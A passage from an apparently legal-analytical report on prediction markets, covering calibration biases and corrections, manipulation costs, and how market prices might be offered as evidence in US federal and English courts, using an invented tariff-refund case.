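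Prices predicted outcomes well overall, and they improved as the event approached. But cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied, and expensive ones won slightly more often, a pattern known as the favourite–longshot bias. People who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money on average.

The paper's main regression can be turned into a correction. With prices in cents and win rates in percent, it gives

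win rate = price − 1.736 + 0.034 × price.

For a 5-cent contract that is 5 − 1.736 + 0.17, or about 3.4%. For a 95-cent contract it is 95 − 1.736 + 3.23, or about 96.5%.

The paper also contains an illustration in which a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time and a 95-cent contract wins 98%. Those figures should not be cited as findings, because they can't both describe the data. Each buyer of Yes at 5 cents trades with a buyer of No at 95 cents, and exactly one of them wins, so the two rates have to add up to 100%.

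The correction varies with the subject. These figures come from applying the same arithmetic to the paper's separate regressions:

| Subject | Win rate at 5 cents | Win rate at 95 cents |
|---|---|---|
| All contracts | 3.4% | 96.5% |
| Economics | 4.2% | 97.3% |
| Climate and weather | 4.2% | 96.9% |
| Politics | 3.2% | 95.2% |
| Crypto | 3.3% | 98.6% |

A claim that pays only if the event happens loses about a third of its value when the probability is corrected from 5% to 3.4%. A $10 million claim is worth $500,000 at the market price and about $340,000 after the correction. At 1 cent the formula gives a negative probability, so an expert needs the actual win rate of 1-cent contracts instead.

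The bias persisted even in the most heavily traded fifth of contracts, where a 5-cent price corresponded to about a 3.5% chance of winning. The researchers saw signs that the bias was weakening in 2025, but in their figures for that year the improvement was among high-priced contracts, and 5-cent contracts still won only about 3.3% of the time.

This correction should not be applied to Polymarket, where the estimated bias depends on how purchases are weighted. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades there. Buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost 19 cents on the dollar when every dollar was weighted equally, though that estimate is too noisy to rule out no loss. They lost 6 cents when every contract was weighted equally and gained 4 cents when every event was. At those rates, a 5-cent contract would win 4.0%, 4.7%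 or 5.2% of the time, respectively.

The answers differ because some events have dozens of contracts. An election with 30 candidates has at least 29 losing contracts, most of them cheap, and an average that counts each contract once includes all of them. Cheap sports contracts made money. An expert who corrects a Polymarket price therefore has to say which average she used and why it suits the contract in the case.

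### Politics and distant events

Prices in the middle of the range also need correcting, at least for some subjects. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, which found political prices too close to 50%, measures this error with a slope. The correction converts the price into odds, raises the odds to the power of the slope, and converts the result back into a price. A slope of 1 leaves the price unchanged, and a higher slope moves it away from 50%.

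For Kalshi's political contracts a week before they close, the slope is 1.83. A price of 70 cents means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, and 2.33 to the power 1.83 is about 4.7, which is a probability of about 83%. For financial contracts more than a month away, the slope is 1.20, so a 40-cent price on a merger would become about 38%. Weather prices close to the event err the other way, and 75 cents there has meant about 69%. (These slope calculations leave out a smaller adjustment for whether Yes or No wins more often overall.)

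Averaged across price levels, political prices on Kalshi were off by almost 12 percentage points, and financial prices by less than two.

Bürgi and colleagues, using the same exchange, found nothing unusual about politics. Their study gives each recorded price the same weight, while the 12-point figure gives more weight to prices at which more contracts traded, and large political trades were further off than small ones. Much of that money was bet on a few elections, so a few results could largely determine the figure. If I applied the 83% correction to a political price, I would also report the uncorrected 70%.

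Prices for distant events drift towards 50% outside politics too. Maresca attributes this to the money that each side ties up. At a price of 20 cents, a Yes buyer ties up 20 cents until the event and a No buyer ties up 80. The No buyer therefore needs a much bigger mispricing to justify the wait, so distant longshots stay too expensive. In Maresca's simulation, paying interest on open positions, as exchanges now do, removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. Kalshi began paying interest only in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, so too few long contracts have ended to tell whether it works with human traders.

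### What it costs to move a price

A price can also be wrong because someone has deliberately manipulated it. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, estimated how much money usually accompanies a five-point price move. The median was about $22,000, ranging from $6,800 for contracts on culture to $110,000 for sports. The estimate covers only the 43% of contracts where trading had a measurable effect on the price.

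One study examined whether someone could cheaply move a market price to get it quoted in the news. It matched trades with 6,990 articles and found that journalists mostly quote prominent markets, which are expensive to move. Dividing the cost of moving a price by the chance that the press cites it gives an expected cost per citation of $0.7 million to $1 million, for obscure and prominent markets alike.

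That reassurance does not apply in court. A litigant who moves an obscure price can cite it without waiting for a journalist to notice. If a $10 million claim depends on the event, raising the price by five points adds $500,000 to the claim's value and takes perhaps $22,000 of buying. The true cost is lower because the litigant can sell the contracts afterwards.

Other traders should push a distorted price back, and older experiments suggest that manipulators can improve accuracy by giving informed traders someone to profit from. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, tested this in a simulated election market. A rich trader with a mistaken view moved the price roughly in proportion to their share of the market's money, and the price then recovered. It recovered more slowly when other traders copied the price or were slow to change their minds. But the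 simulated traders kept receiving new information about the race. Traders in a small merger contract may get no new information for months, so a false price could last much longer.

Limits on stakes, like the Iowa markets' $500 cap, used to make this harder. Diercks and colleagues put Kalshi's maximum exposure at $7 million per market.

Manipulators can sometimes target the event a contract is based on instead of the contract's price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) concerns Polymarket's short-term crypto contracts, where a trader can profit by pushing the cryptocurrency's price at the moment that decides the payout. On 30 July 2026, Polymarket announced a change to how it settles these contracts. Nobody can push the inflation rate in this way, which is another reason to trust economic contracts more.

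### The Pentagon's market and Predictocracy

Proposals for official use of these markets are much older than Kalshi. In 2003 the Pentagon was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, in which experts and members of the public would have bet on events of interest to the Defense Department. Most of the questions would have concerned topics such as economic growth and political instability in foreign countries. But the project's website gave the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as examples, and several senators called the project morally repugnant. The Pentagon cancelled it before trading began, so it provides no evidence about the accuracy of such markets.

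The law professor Michael Abramowicz went much further in his book *Predictocracy* (2007), proposing that markets do some of the work of courts and agencies. In his version of a civil trial, the court would publish the evidence and traders would bet on what a jury would decide. A small random sample of cases would go to real juries, whose verdicts would settle the bets on those cases. The market price would determine the outcome of all the others.

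If a court has 1,000 claims and sends 50 to juries, traders who don't know which 50 have a reason to study every case. The juries never see the price, which avoids the circularity that arises when a judge follows it. However, each bet has only a 5% chance of counting, so traders have little reason to study a $20,000 claim carefully, and a party with a lot at stake could still push the price up by buying.

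Abramowicz suggested that agencies use markets to forecast how a later decision-maker would judge a policy. An agency could then see in advance whether its plan was likely to look like a mistake, and the forecast might restrain officials who followed their own ideology.

### What an agency would have to explain

A US agency can consider a market price without applying the courts' rules of evidence, which do not bind it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets agencies receive almost any evidence in a formal hearing, provided they have a policy of excluding what is irrelevant or repetitive. In *Richardson v Perales* (1971) the Supreme Court allowed a benefits agency to rely on doctors' written reports even though they were hearsay.

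A court can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v State Farm* (1983), the agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. When it makes a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and answer the important ones. Courts have also expected agencies to reveal the technical data behind a rule early enough for people to criticise it.

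Suppose an agency writing a rule cites a recession contract priced at 15 cents to justify assuming steady growth for the next two years. A trade association comments that the contract has had only $900 in trades and expires after one year. If the agency ignores the comment, a court may send the rule back, even if 15% was a good estimate.

Agencies already use prices from ordinary financial markets this way. The US Energy Information Administration publishes a range for future oil prices that it derives from options trading. The agency averages prices over five trading days and leaves out months in which too few options trade. Both practices would suit event contracts. A five-day average, for example, is harder to manipulate than a single price. The Federal Reserve's reports to Congress also describe the path of interest rates that markets expect.

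There is no well-known example of an agency basing a rule or decision on a prediction-market price, though one could easily go unnoticed in the footnotes of a long document. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) cites the closest thing, a late 2025 article in the US Army's military intelligence bulletin on using prediction-market data to assess threats to national security. The Pentagon had hoped to do something similar in 2003.

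An agency should be most careful with contracts on its own decisions. Diercks and colleagues suggest that the Fed could use contracts on its interest-rate decisions to check whether the public has understood its signals, which is sensible. Using them to choose the rate would be circular, because their prices reflect traders' predictions of what the Fed will do.

### Are markets worst where law needs them most?

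*Prediction Markets and Law* (Allensworth 2009) made the best-known case against all these proposals. Its author, the legal scholar Rebecca Haw Allensworth, argued that markets work when information is spread among many people, when the event is the sum of many decisions (such as an election), and when the event is certain to happen or at least easy to define. She thought legal decisions seldom meet those conditions, and she identified three kinds of question on which markets fail and answers would be most useful in law.

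In May 2003, traders gave the United States a nearly 80% chance of finding weapons of mass destruction in Iraq by September. The few people who knew the truth had strong reasons to keep quiet. A salesman might reveal a small secret for a small profit, but a White House aide would risk a career by doing so, and a terrorist might risk his life.

Hours before President Bush nominated John Roberts to the Supreme Court in 2005, the contract on Judge Edith Clement stood at 80 cents and the one on Roberts at about 2 cents. Newspapers had reported that Clement was likely, traders bought her contract, and its rising price seemed to confirm the reports. But the choice was one person's, and nobody outside a small circle knew more than the newspapers had reported. Allensworth applied the same point to Abramowicz's trial market, which would average out the view of a lone juror who holds out against a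 conviction or a verdict, although the law deliberately gives that juror a say.

The longshot bias is worst at low prices, such as those for rare disasters. A market on a preventable disaster can also be self-defeating, because if a high price prompts the government to prevent the disaster, the traders who foresaw it lose their money.

The famous failures are weaker evidence than they look, since an 80-cent contract should lose one time in five and Allensworth chose these examples because they lost. She conceded that the 80% for Clement might have been right. Her reasons for expecting failure are more persuasive, and events since 2024 allow a fairer test of those reasons.

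She was right that a market price can reveal little about a secret, but too optimistic about the people who know it. Her theory predicts that a person with a great deal to lose will not bet. Prosecutors say that Van Dyke did, and Vincent's *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes* describes similar charges against an Israeli reservist and a civilian over bets on the war with Iran. Yet the price of the Maduro contract stayed low through all the allegedly informed buying, so the public learned little from it. The tariff market also drifted away from the right answer while the justices knew it.

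Small groups can still surprise traders. Shortly before the cardinals elected Robert Prevost pope in May 2025, prediction markets gave him about a 1% chance. The Fed's rate-setting committee also meets in private and has only 12 voting members, yet Kalshi's favourite on the eve of each meeting has been right every time since 2022. Traders predict the Fed better because its officials spend weeks explaining what they are likely to do and why, while cardinals do not. How much decision-makers reveal matters more than how few of them there are. A judge who asks many questions at a hearing reveals more than the cardinals but less than the Fed.

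The argument about disasters has held up best. Cheap contracts on Kalshi still win less often than their prices imply, and the exchange's lowest price is 1 cent. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected loss is $10 million. Using the price of a 1-cent contract as the probability would raise that estimate to $1 billion.

Courts and agencies constantly need forecasts of inflation, interest rates, unemployment and demand, and these meet all three of Allensworth's conditions. Her broader claim that markets are least accurate where they are most needed in law is therefore too strong. She accepted that markets could supply such background facts but thought the niche was small. Markets on core inflation and the unemployment rate, which did not exist in 2009, are now about as accurate as the economists.

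### Citing a price as a forecast

A price cited as a forecast needs more than the contract's wording and the name of the exchange. With invented figures, a good citation might read:

As of 4 p.m. New York time on 9 March 2026, Kalshi's contract on consumer prices rising by more than 0.5% in February had last traded at 5 cents, with a bid of 4 and an ask of 6. It had stayed between 4 and 7 cents all week. Traders had staked $210,000 on it, $60,000 of that in the past week. The February figure was due in two days, and the Bloomberg consensus forecast was a rise of 0.3%. Kalshi's economic contracts at this price have paid out about 4% of the time.

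Each part answers an objection. The week's range makes it hard to argue that one large order produced the price. Recent volume matters more than total volume, because a contract can have attracted $200,000 in January and nothing since. The spread limits how precise any argument can be, so a case that depends on the difference between 4% and 6% should not rest on this contract. Readers can judge from the time left until the release how much to worry about drift towards 50%.

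People will be most tempted to leave out the comparison forecast, especially when it disagrees with the market price. If economists expect 0.3% and the market price implies a 40% chance of more than 0.5%, the gap needs an explanation, such as news since the survey or a risk premium. Where no comparison exists, as with most mergers and lawsuits, whoever cites the price should say so.

The uncorrected price should come first, followed by the correction and the source of the correction. A reader can then reject the correction and still use the price. Correcting the price without saying so would hide a choice between several studies that disagree.

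Newsrooms need a shorter version. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend giving the exchange, the contract's wording, the time, the recent volume and whether unusually one-sided trading caused the latest price move. They compare this to reporting a poll's sample size and dates. Vincent, who directs journalism ethics at Santa Clara University, warns against showing market odds beside polls as if they measured the same thing. A poll estimates how people intend to vote and weights groups proportionally, while a market price reflects what bettors expect and gives more weight to those with more money. Polymarket gave Eric Swalwell a 64% chance of becoming governor of California while polls had Republicans ahead. A newspaper investigation then ended his lead on the market.

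Vincent also advises caution with local contracts, where a few hundred dollars may be the whole market. For these contracts, "Traders on Kalshi were paying 40 cents" is safer than "there is a 40% chance", and it is often best to leave the number out.

Several large news organisations, including CNN, CNBC and Dow Jones, have data deals with the exchanges, which they should disclose wherever they publish the odds. A newsroom should also tell readers when its own reporting may settle a contract whose odds it quotes. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian of the *Times of Israel* reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground near Beit Shemesh. Polymarket users had staked about $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, more than 90% of it after the event, and intercepted missiles did not count. People who stood to lose sent Fabian death threats to make him change the story, and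 someone offered a colleague a share of the winnings to persuade him.

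## Offering a prediction-market price in a US federal court, rule by rule

A newspaper can print a prediction-market price beside the contract's wording and let readers judge it, but a lawyer offering the price in a US federal court must also satisfy the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern what a jury may hear. The invented case below shows how each rule applies.

An importer had paid $1 million under the emergency tariffs at issue in *Learning Resources*. On 4 November 2025, the day before the Supreme Court heard the case, it took a broker's advice and sold its right to a refund for $300,000. The tariffs fell in February 2026, and the importer sued the broker for underpricing the claim. On the day of the sale, prediction markets put the chance that the tariffs would fall at about 60%. If importers then had a 70% chance of getting their money back, the claim was worth

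0.60 × 0.70 × $1 million = $420,000

before any discount for delay. The importer wants the missing $120,000.

### The number the market does not supply

As with the $4 million refund claim discussed earlier, the market supplies only the first number, so the 70% must come from another source. The broker's lawyer will attack the 70% first, because if it were 50%, the claim would have been worth exactly $300,000 and the importer would have lost nothing.

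Refunds were in doubt. Many importers feared that once customs "liquidated" a shipment, or fixed its final duty, no court could change it. The US Court of International Trade held on 15 December 2025 that it could, according to Orrick's *What Importers and Claim Purchasers Need to Know About Preserving Tariff Refund* (2025). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Court Affirms Importers’ Access to Potential IEEPA Tariff Refunds* reports that the government told the court it had repeatedly conceded this point in other tariff cases. Even after the Supreme Court ruled, the Liberty Justice Center, which represented some of the winning importers, had to file motions in two courts to start the refunds. In late May 2026 the government was preparing to appeal an order that extended refunds to all importers, according to Mohawk Global's *IEEPA Refund Litigation Update* (2026).

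The importer would like the jury to hear about the December order, and the broker will reply that no buyer could have known of it on 4 November. The importer can cite *Sinclair Refining v Jenkins Petroleum* (1933), in which Justice Cardozo called later experience "a book of wisdom" for valuing a patent at an earlier date. But if later events count, so does the February ruling, which turns the 60% into 100% and makes the claim worth $700,000. The broker would then use the market price to remind the jury that nobody knew on 4 November how the case would end. An importer who wants to rely on the price should accept the same cut-off date for both numbers.

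Delay matters as much as either probability. A buyer who expected to wait 18 months and wanted a return of 15% a year would have paid about $341,000 for the claim. A buyer who wanted 25% would have paid about $300,500, almost exactly what the importer got.

### Relevance

The price easily meets Rule 401's low standard for relevance, because the case depends on the claim's value on 4 November, which includes the chance of winning. The price after the argument, when the chance that the tariffs would be struck down had risen to about 75%, is much harder to justify, because the importer had already sold the claim.

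The price can also be evidence whether or not it was accurate. If the broker told the importer that the tariffs were almost certain to survive, a public price implying that they probably wouldn't is evidence that the broker ignored or concealed something anyone could look up.

In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed writing the two main standards for admitting evidence into Rule 104. A party would need to convince the judge only that a jury could reasonably find the evidence relevant. On most other questions of admissibility, the party would have to persuade the judge that the necessary facts are more likely than not true, as the Supreme Court already requires. For a party offering a prediction-market price, the expert rules will therefore be much harder to satisfy than the relevance test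 in Rule 401.

A judge can still exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 if the danger of misleading the jury, or of certain other harms such as wasted time, substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The word "substantially" makes the test favour admission. The broker's best arguments under this rule concern how jurors treat percentages, which is discussed below.

### Whether a price is a statement

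The rule against hearsay covers statements, which Rule 801 defines as anything a person says, writes or does and intends as an assertion. Someone who buys a contract at 60 cents intends to make money. Her purchase reveals a belief, but she doesn't intend it as an assertion.

In the English case *Wright v Tatham* (1837), Baron Parke imagined a sea captain who inspects a ship thoroughly and then sails in it with his family. Parke thought the voyage would be hearsay if offered to prove that the ship was sound, because it amounted to the captain's opinion. The drafters of the federal rules rejected that view, since people rarely stake their safety or money on something to mislead a future court. That reasoning applies well to a trader, unless the trader is trying to influence a court.

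The exchange's report of the trades raises a separate hearsay question. Software, not a person, often generates a display such as "Last traded at 40 cents". In *United States v Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a marker and coordinates placed automatically on a Google Earth image were not hearsay, because a machine had produced them. The court said that any doubts about their accuracy belonged under the rules on authentication. An automatic price display should get the same treatment.

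A person who copies the price into an article does make a statement. In January 2026 the freight company Kuehne+Nagel told customers, in *Stage is set for tariff refunds if Supreme Court rules against Trump*, that Polymarket's odds of the Court allowing the tariffs had risen to 33% from a low of 22%. A lawyer who offers that article to prove the odds adds an unnecessary layer of hearsay and should use the exchange's own data instead.

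### The exception for market quotations

If a judge does treat the price as hearsay, Rule 803(17) offers an exception for market quotations and other compilations "generally relied on by the public or by persons in particular occupations". According to Carolina Academic Press' *Market Reports; Commercial Lists*, such listings are considered reliable because people depend on them, which gives the compiler a reason to get them right. Kuehne+Nagel's page is useful here as evidence that people in the trade followed the odds.

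Courts read the exception narrowly. According to Babcock (2016), who collected several of the cases below, many courts also consider whether the party needs the listing or could have proved the fact another way.

| Case | What a party offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v Woods* (2003) | An insurance-industry database of vehicles | Admitted |
| *Jianniney v State* (Delaware, 2008) | MapQuest's estimated driving times | Outside the exception |
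| *Colvin v Ameri-National* (Arizona, 2011) | Kelley Blue Book values for a Honda | Admissible, but not enough to prove what the car was worth |
| *Bianco v Globus Medical* (2014) | Stock analysts' reports and trade publications | Rejected as a whole, though redacted versions might qualify |
| *Personal Audio v CBS* (2014) | A LinkedIn profile, to show where someone was | Rejected |
| *In re C.R. Bard* (2016) | Warnings in a safety data sheet | Outside the exception, but admissible to show notice |

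Courts generally accept lists of recorded facts but distrust opinions, estimates and warnings, even in a widely used publication. "The contract traded at 40 cents at 4 p.m." is a recorded fact, whereas "The government had a 40% chance" is an estimate, more like MapQuest's driving time.

*Colvin* is the most useful precedent for the broker. The court admitted the Blue Book, but it gave a range of values, and the owner offered no evidence of his car's condition. An importer who proves the price but offers no evidence of the contract's terms, or of how much traders had at stake, is in much the same position. *Bard* helps the importer, because even if a listing can't be used to prove that its contents are true, it can still show what the broker had reason to know.

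The Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute on sales that nearly every state has adopted, is more generous. Section 2-724 makes published market reports admissible to prove the price of goods, and how they were compiled affects only their weight. But event contracts aren't goods, and the importer wants to infer a probability from the price, while the parties to a wheat dispute want the price itself.

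### Proving that the price is genuine

The price needs authentication under Rule 901, as Van Dyke's trading records do. In *Skyline Potato v Hi-Land Potato* (2013), a New Mexico judge required authentication even of a document showing a fall in potato prices. A screenshot taken by a paralegal in 2027 is a poor way to prove a price from 2025. The importer should ask the exchange for its log of trades and quotes on 4 November, with a certificate under Rule 902(13) in place of live testimony.

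The importer needs more than the certificate. According to the Advisory Committee's notes, the certificate proves where a record came from, but the other side may still object that the information is unreliable. The certificate also has to identify the kind of price.

Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a record by showing that the system behind it produces accurate results, but the rule may come under review. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, examines how federal courts used the rule between 2020 and April 2026. A memo to the Advisory Committee had warned that repealing the rule could make "simple machine-generated evidence" harder to authenticate, a category that would include a price log.

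The importer could avoid much of this work through judicial notice under Rule 201. Federal judges often take judicial notice of old share prices, and Babcock mentions one who did the same with a city directory from the 1960s. A judge could take notice that a named contract last traded at 40 cents at a stated time.

A judge would make a serious mistake by taking judicial notice that the tariffs had a 60% chance of falling. Reasonable people can dispute that figure, and in a civil case the judge would have to instruct the jury to accept the traders' guess as conclusive. The importer's lawyer should draft the request in cents, and the broker's lawyer should check that it contains no percentage.

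### What an expert has to add

An expert has to explain how a 40-cent price on a government win translates into a 60% chance that the importer wins, and that testimony has to pass Rule 702's reliability test.

Rule 703 makes the hearsay argument less important. An expert may rely on inadmissible data if experts in the field reasonably rely on such data. She may reveal the data to the jury only if its value in helping them assess her opinion substantially outweighs the prejudice. This reverses the balance in Rule 403. So an expert may be able to base an opinion on an inadmissible price, and the jury may hear the opinion without the price.

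She could cite literature such as Katten's *Trading on Tomorrow* (2026), which the law firm wrote with economists from the consultancy NERA. It describes a price as a collective assessment of probability and relies on studies that found prediction markets faster and more accurate than polls or expert opinion. Much of the older evidence comes from elections, however, and in cross-examination the broker's lawyer should ask for a calibration study of contracts on court rulings, which does not appear to exist.

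Without such a study, she needs to be careful about four things.

1. Liquidity. How much traders were offering on 4 November, and at what spread, matters more than the total that the market eventually drew. If the honest range was 55% to 65%, the claim was worth between $385,000 and $455,000, and the expert should give the range.
2. Bias. Political prices on Kalshi have tended to sit too close to 50%, so the true chance may have been above 60%. Importers who bought "government wins" contracts as insurance would also have pushed the displayed chance of the tariffs falling down. Both points favour the importer, but neither has a measured size for Supreme Court cases, and an expert who raises 60% to 68% on the strength of them invites a motion to exclude her.
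3. Wording. The case covered two sets of tariffs, one that the government justified by drug trafficking and another that it justified by trade deficits. If the importer had paid only one of them, a contract on the case as a whole is an imperfect match. And if the contract paid No when the Court dismissed the case without deciding it, some of the 60% belongs to outcomes in which the tariffs survived.
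4. The other number. An economist who studies markets has no special knowledge of customs refunds. Allen and colleagues note that courts can exclude a generally qualified damages expert who lacks the background for the particular case, such as a labour economist in a securities dispute.

The importer will therefore probably need another witness to support the 70%. A former customs official could describe how refunds worked after earlier rulings. A trader in refund claims might be even better, since she would know what buyers were paying that week. If similar claims were selling for 30 cents on the dollar, the broker would have a strong argument against the whole calculation, much as HP's purchase outweighed the share price as evidence in *Aruba*. The importer would have to explain why everyone else was underpricing the claims too.

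Comparable sales would also test the two probabilities together. If careful buyers were paying 38 cents on the dollar, they either put the chance of a refund near 70% and wanted very little compensation for waiting, or put the chance higher and discounted heavily.

### Could proposed Rule 707 reach a price?

Rule 702's reliability test applies to witnesses, so a party can try to avoid it by offering a computer's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 was an attempt to close that gap. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. No rule squarely prevents this. Bellin looks to the hearsay rules for a solution, but the Advisory Committee thinks they probably don't apply, because nobody can cross-examine a program.

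The first draft would have applied Rule 702's tests to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Critics said the term covered far too much. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, it includes a computer printout. It would also include a price on a screen. But an exchange's record that a trade happened at 40 cents does not need an expert, so even the first draft should not have applied to it. The draft was more likely to apply to a website's claim that 40 cents means a 40% chance.

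The Committee's redraft covers only artificial intelligence, which it defines as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". An exchange's software matches buyers with sellers, who make the predictions themselves, so it probably falls outside the definition. The broker could argue that AI programs do some of the trading and that the price is partly their output. That argument would be weak for the tariff market, but stronger for a small contract in which two or three bots post nearly all the quotes. The redraft also exempts facts that a court may judicially notice, so the price quotation by itself would be exempt even if the definition covered it.

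The proposed rule is not law. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the public comment period closed in February 2026, and in June the committee that oversees the federal rules sent the proposal back for more study. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the Advisory Committee then scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether it needed the rule at all. By early November officials were moving towards shelving the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. For now, only the ordinary rules apply to a witness who simply repeats a market price.

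### Trading to create evidence

The importer sued months after the sale, and nobody can change the price on 4 November by trading in 2026, so the objection that a party could manipulate the price to create its own evidence is weaker in this case. The danger is greatest when someone can predict the valuation date. For instance, the buyer of the refund claim could have pushed the price down the day before making an offer.

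The incentive to manipulate the price is also small here. A five-point move in the market price changes the value of the importer's claim by 0.05 × 0.70 × $1 million, or $35,000, so trying to move a market this large would probably lose money. On a $50 million claim, the same move would be worth $1.75 million.

K&L Gates's concerns about prediction markets include trading meant to make a narrative appear to be gaining momentum, and a party to a lawsuit could have a financial reason to trade this way. Federal law requires licensed exchanges to detect and investigate breaches of their rules, and forbids them to list contracts that are easy to manipulate. The importer's lawyer can mention both duties, but Brattle's *The Challenges of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (2026) is about how hard manipulation is to spot.

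The rules of evidence contain no special remedy for a party trading to influence the case. Unlike the business-records exception, Rule 803(17) has no clause that lets an opponent show that the source is untrustworthy, so the opponent has to make that argument under Rule 403 or in challenging the expert. Pre-trial discovery is more useful, because the broker can demand records of the importer's exchange accounts and wallets. The expert can recalculate the price without the importer's trades or average it over the previous week. A judge who finds that a party traded to influence the case would have good reason to exclude the price and tell the jury why.

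A party may have moved the price innocently, by hedging. It should still disclose those trades, because the contracts may have offset part of its loss.

### Prices from unlawful markets

The trial may take place in a state that treats prediction markets as illegal gambling. New York sued Kalshi for $36 billion on that theory in July 2026, according to Steptoe's *The Expanding Role of Consumer Protection Laws in Prediction Markets Litigation*. A federal judge blocked Minnesota's ban on the markets the same month, as Crowell's *AG Watch* reports. The Supreme Court may settle the matter, but on 7 December Kalshi asked it to wait, arguing that the CFTC's new rules had changed the dispute (Gouker (2026), *Kalshi Doesn’t Want SCOTUS To Take Case Yet, But Nevada Does*).

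No court appears to have decided whether a party may offer a price from an unlawful market. The text of Rule 402 strongly suggests that a party may. Relevant evidence is admissible unless the Constitution, a federal statute, the Federal Rules of Evidence or other Supreme Court rules provide otherwise, and state gambling law is none of these.

The closest Supreme Court case also involved betting. In *United States v Janis* (1976), Los Angeles police had seized a bookmaker's records under a defective warrant, and the Court allowed the IRS to use them to calculate the tax he owed. Nobody thought the illegality of the bets made the figures useless as evidence of how much people had bet. Prosecutors likewise call police officers to testify about the street price of drugs.

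The illegality of a bet matters more when someone asks a court to enforce it, as the litigants did in Lord Mansfield's time. The importer wants to use a number that other people's bets produced, not to collect winnings.

Illegality can still reduce the weight of the price. In early November 2025 Polymarket's main platform was supposed to exclude Americans, the people best placed to follow a US court case. Kalshi held a federal licence, and a contract on tariffs has an obvious economic connection that sports contracts lack. The importer should lead with Kalshi's price and use Polymarket's as a check.

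### When jurors take 60% as the answer

Jurors could misuse the number in two ways. They might reason that the importer wins because 60% is more than half, although the figure has nothing to do with whether the broker did anything wrong. Or they might award 60% of the million, less the $300,000 already received. That award would be $300,000, two and a half times what the importer's own calculation supports, because it ignores the chance that the refunds never come.

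Courts have long worried that numbers can mislead jurors. In *People v Collins* (1968), a prosecutor had a mathematics instructor multiply together guesses at how common a couple's features were, such as a yellow car and a blonde ponytail, to suggest that the chance of another couple matching was 1 in 12 million. The California Supreme Court overturned the conviction and called mathematics "a veritable sorcerer in our computerized society".

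The refund calculation is less dangerous because each number concerns money and the broker can dispute each one. A judge can also reduce the risk by using Rule 49 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to give the jury a form with separate questions about the chance on 4 November that the tariffs would fall, the chance of a refund if they did, and the discount for waiting. The jurors then cannot skip the 70%. She can also tell them that the price is what traders were paying. Vincent asks whether the odds that journalists quote are probabilities, and jurors should hear that question before they multiply the numbers.

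If no jury is sitting, much of this objection disappears, since judges generally trust themselves to give a number its proper weight.

### A future chance and a past fact

A 60% probability can be the right answer to the importer's question and a useless answer to most others.

On 4 November the Supreme Court had not yet ruled, so the claim was worth a fraction of its face value, like the contingent debt in *Xonics*. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American law that many courts follow, takes the same approach. When a broken promise depended on an uncertain event, the injured party may recover the value of its conditional right at the time of the breach. As with the merger, the standard of proof applies to the importer's estimate of the chance, and the chance itself can be below one half. At 30%, the claim would have been worth $210,000.

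The law treats past events differently. Suppose the importer also alleges that the broker received an offer of $400,000 and hid it. If the jury thinks this more likely than not, the law treats it as established. Otherwise, the importer gets nothing for it. In *Mallett v McMonagle* (1970), Lord Diplock said of a court deciding past facts that "[a]nything that is more probable than not it treats as certain".

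A general likelihood may not be enough to prove a fact, even when it exceeds one half. In *Smith v Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car off the road at night, and only one company had a licence to run buses on that street. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the licence did not prove the bus was the company's, although the odds favoured it, because nothing tied that particular bus to the company.

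A contract on whether the broker hid an offer would have the same defect. A price of 60 cents would reflect traders' guesses from the pleadings and gossip, while the jury could read the broker's emails and watch him answer questions. If the jury also counted the price, it would be giving weight to the opinions of people who hadn't heard the evidence. And if the contract settled on the verdict, the price would be a forecast of the jury's own decision.

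The distinction depends on what was unknown at the relevant date, and some facts are hard to classify. For example, whether the justices had already made up their minds by 4 November is a question about the past, but the answer makes no difference for the importer's purposes because nobody buying claims could find out.

### Filings and rulings so far

Web and news coverage through early December 2026 shows no court filing, expert report or ruling that quotes prediction-market odds to prove how likely an event was. Examples may still exist, since paid case-law databases might include one in a footnote, and expert reports in civil cases often never become public.

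Lawyers have quoted prices for other purposes. The CFTC quoted them in its complaint against Van Dyke to show that his information was material and secret, and the traders suing Kalshi over Khamenei quoted them to show what the company led customers to believe. No judge appears to have ruled on whether prices can be used as evidence for either purpose.

The first test may well come from refund claims or a failed merger, where a party has to value a chance on a particular day and the exchange has recorded the market price for that day. It could also come in an expert's spreadsheet that nobody challenges.

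### English civil courts and arbitration

In England, most of the argument over hearsay would disappear, because under the Civil Evidence Act 1995 a civil court cannot exclude evidence on the ground that it is hearsay. The judge instead decides how much weight it deserves, considering, among other things, whether someone made the statement at the time of the events, whether it contains hearsay within hearsay, and whether anyone involved had a motive to misrepresent matters. The timing of a price log would count in its favor, because it records prices as they occur. Evidence that a party had been trading would count against it, because the party may have had a motive to distort the price.

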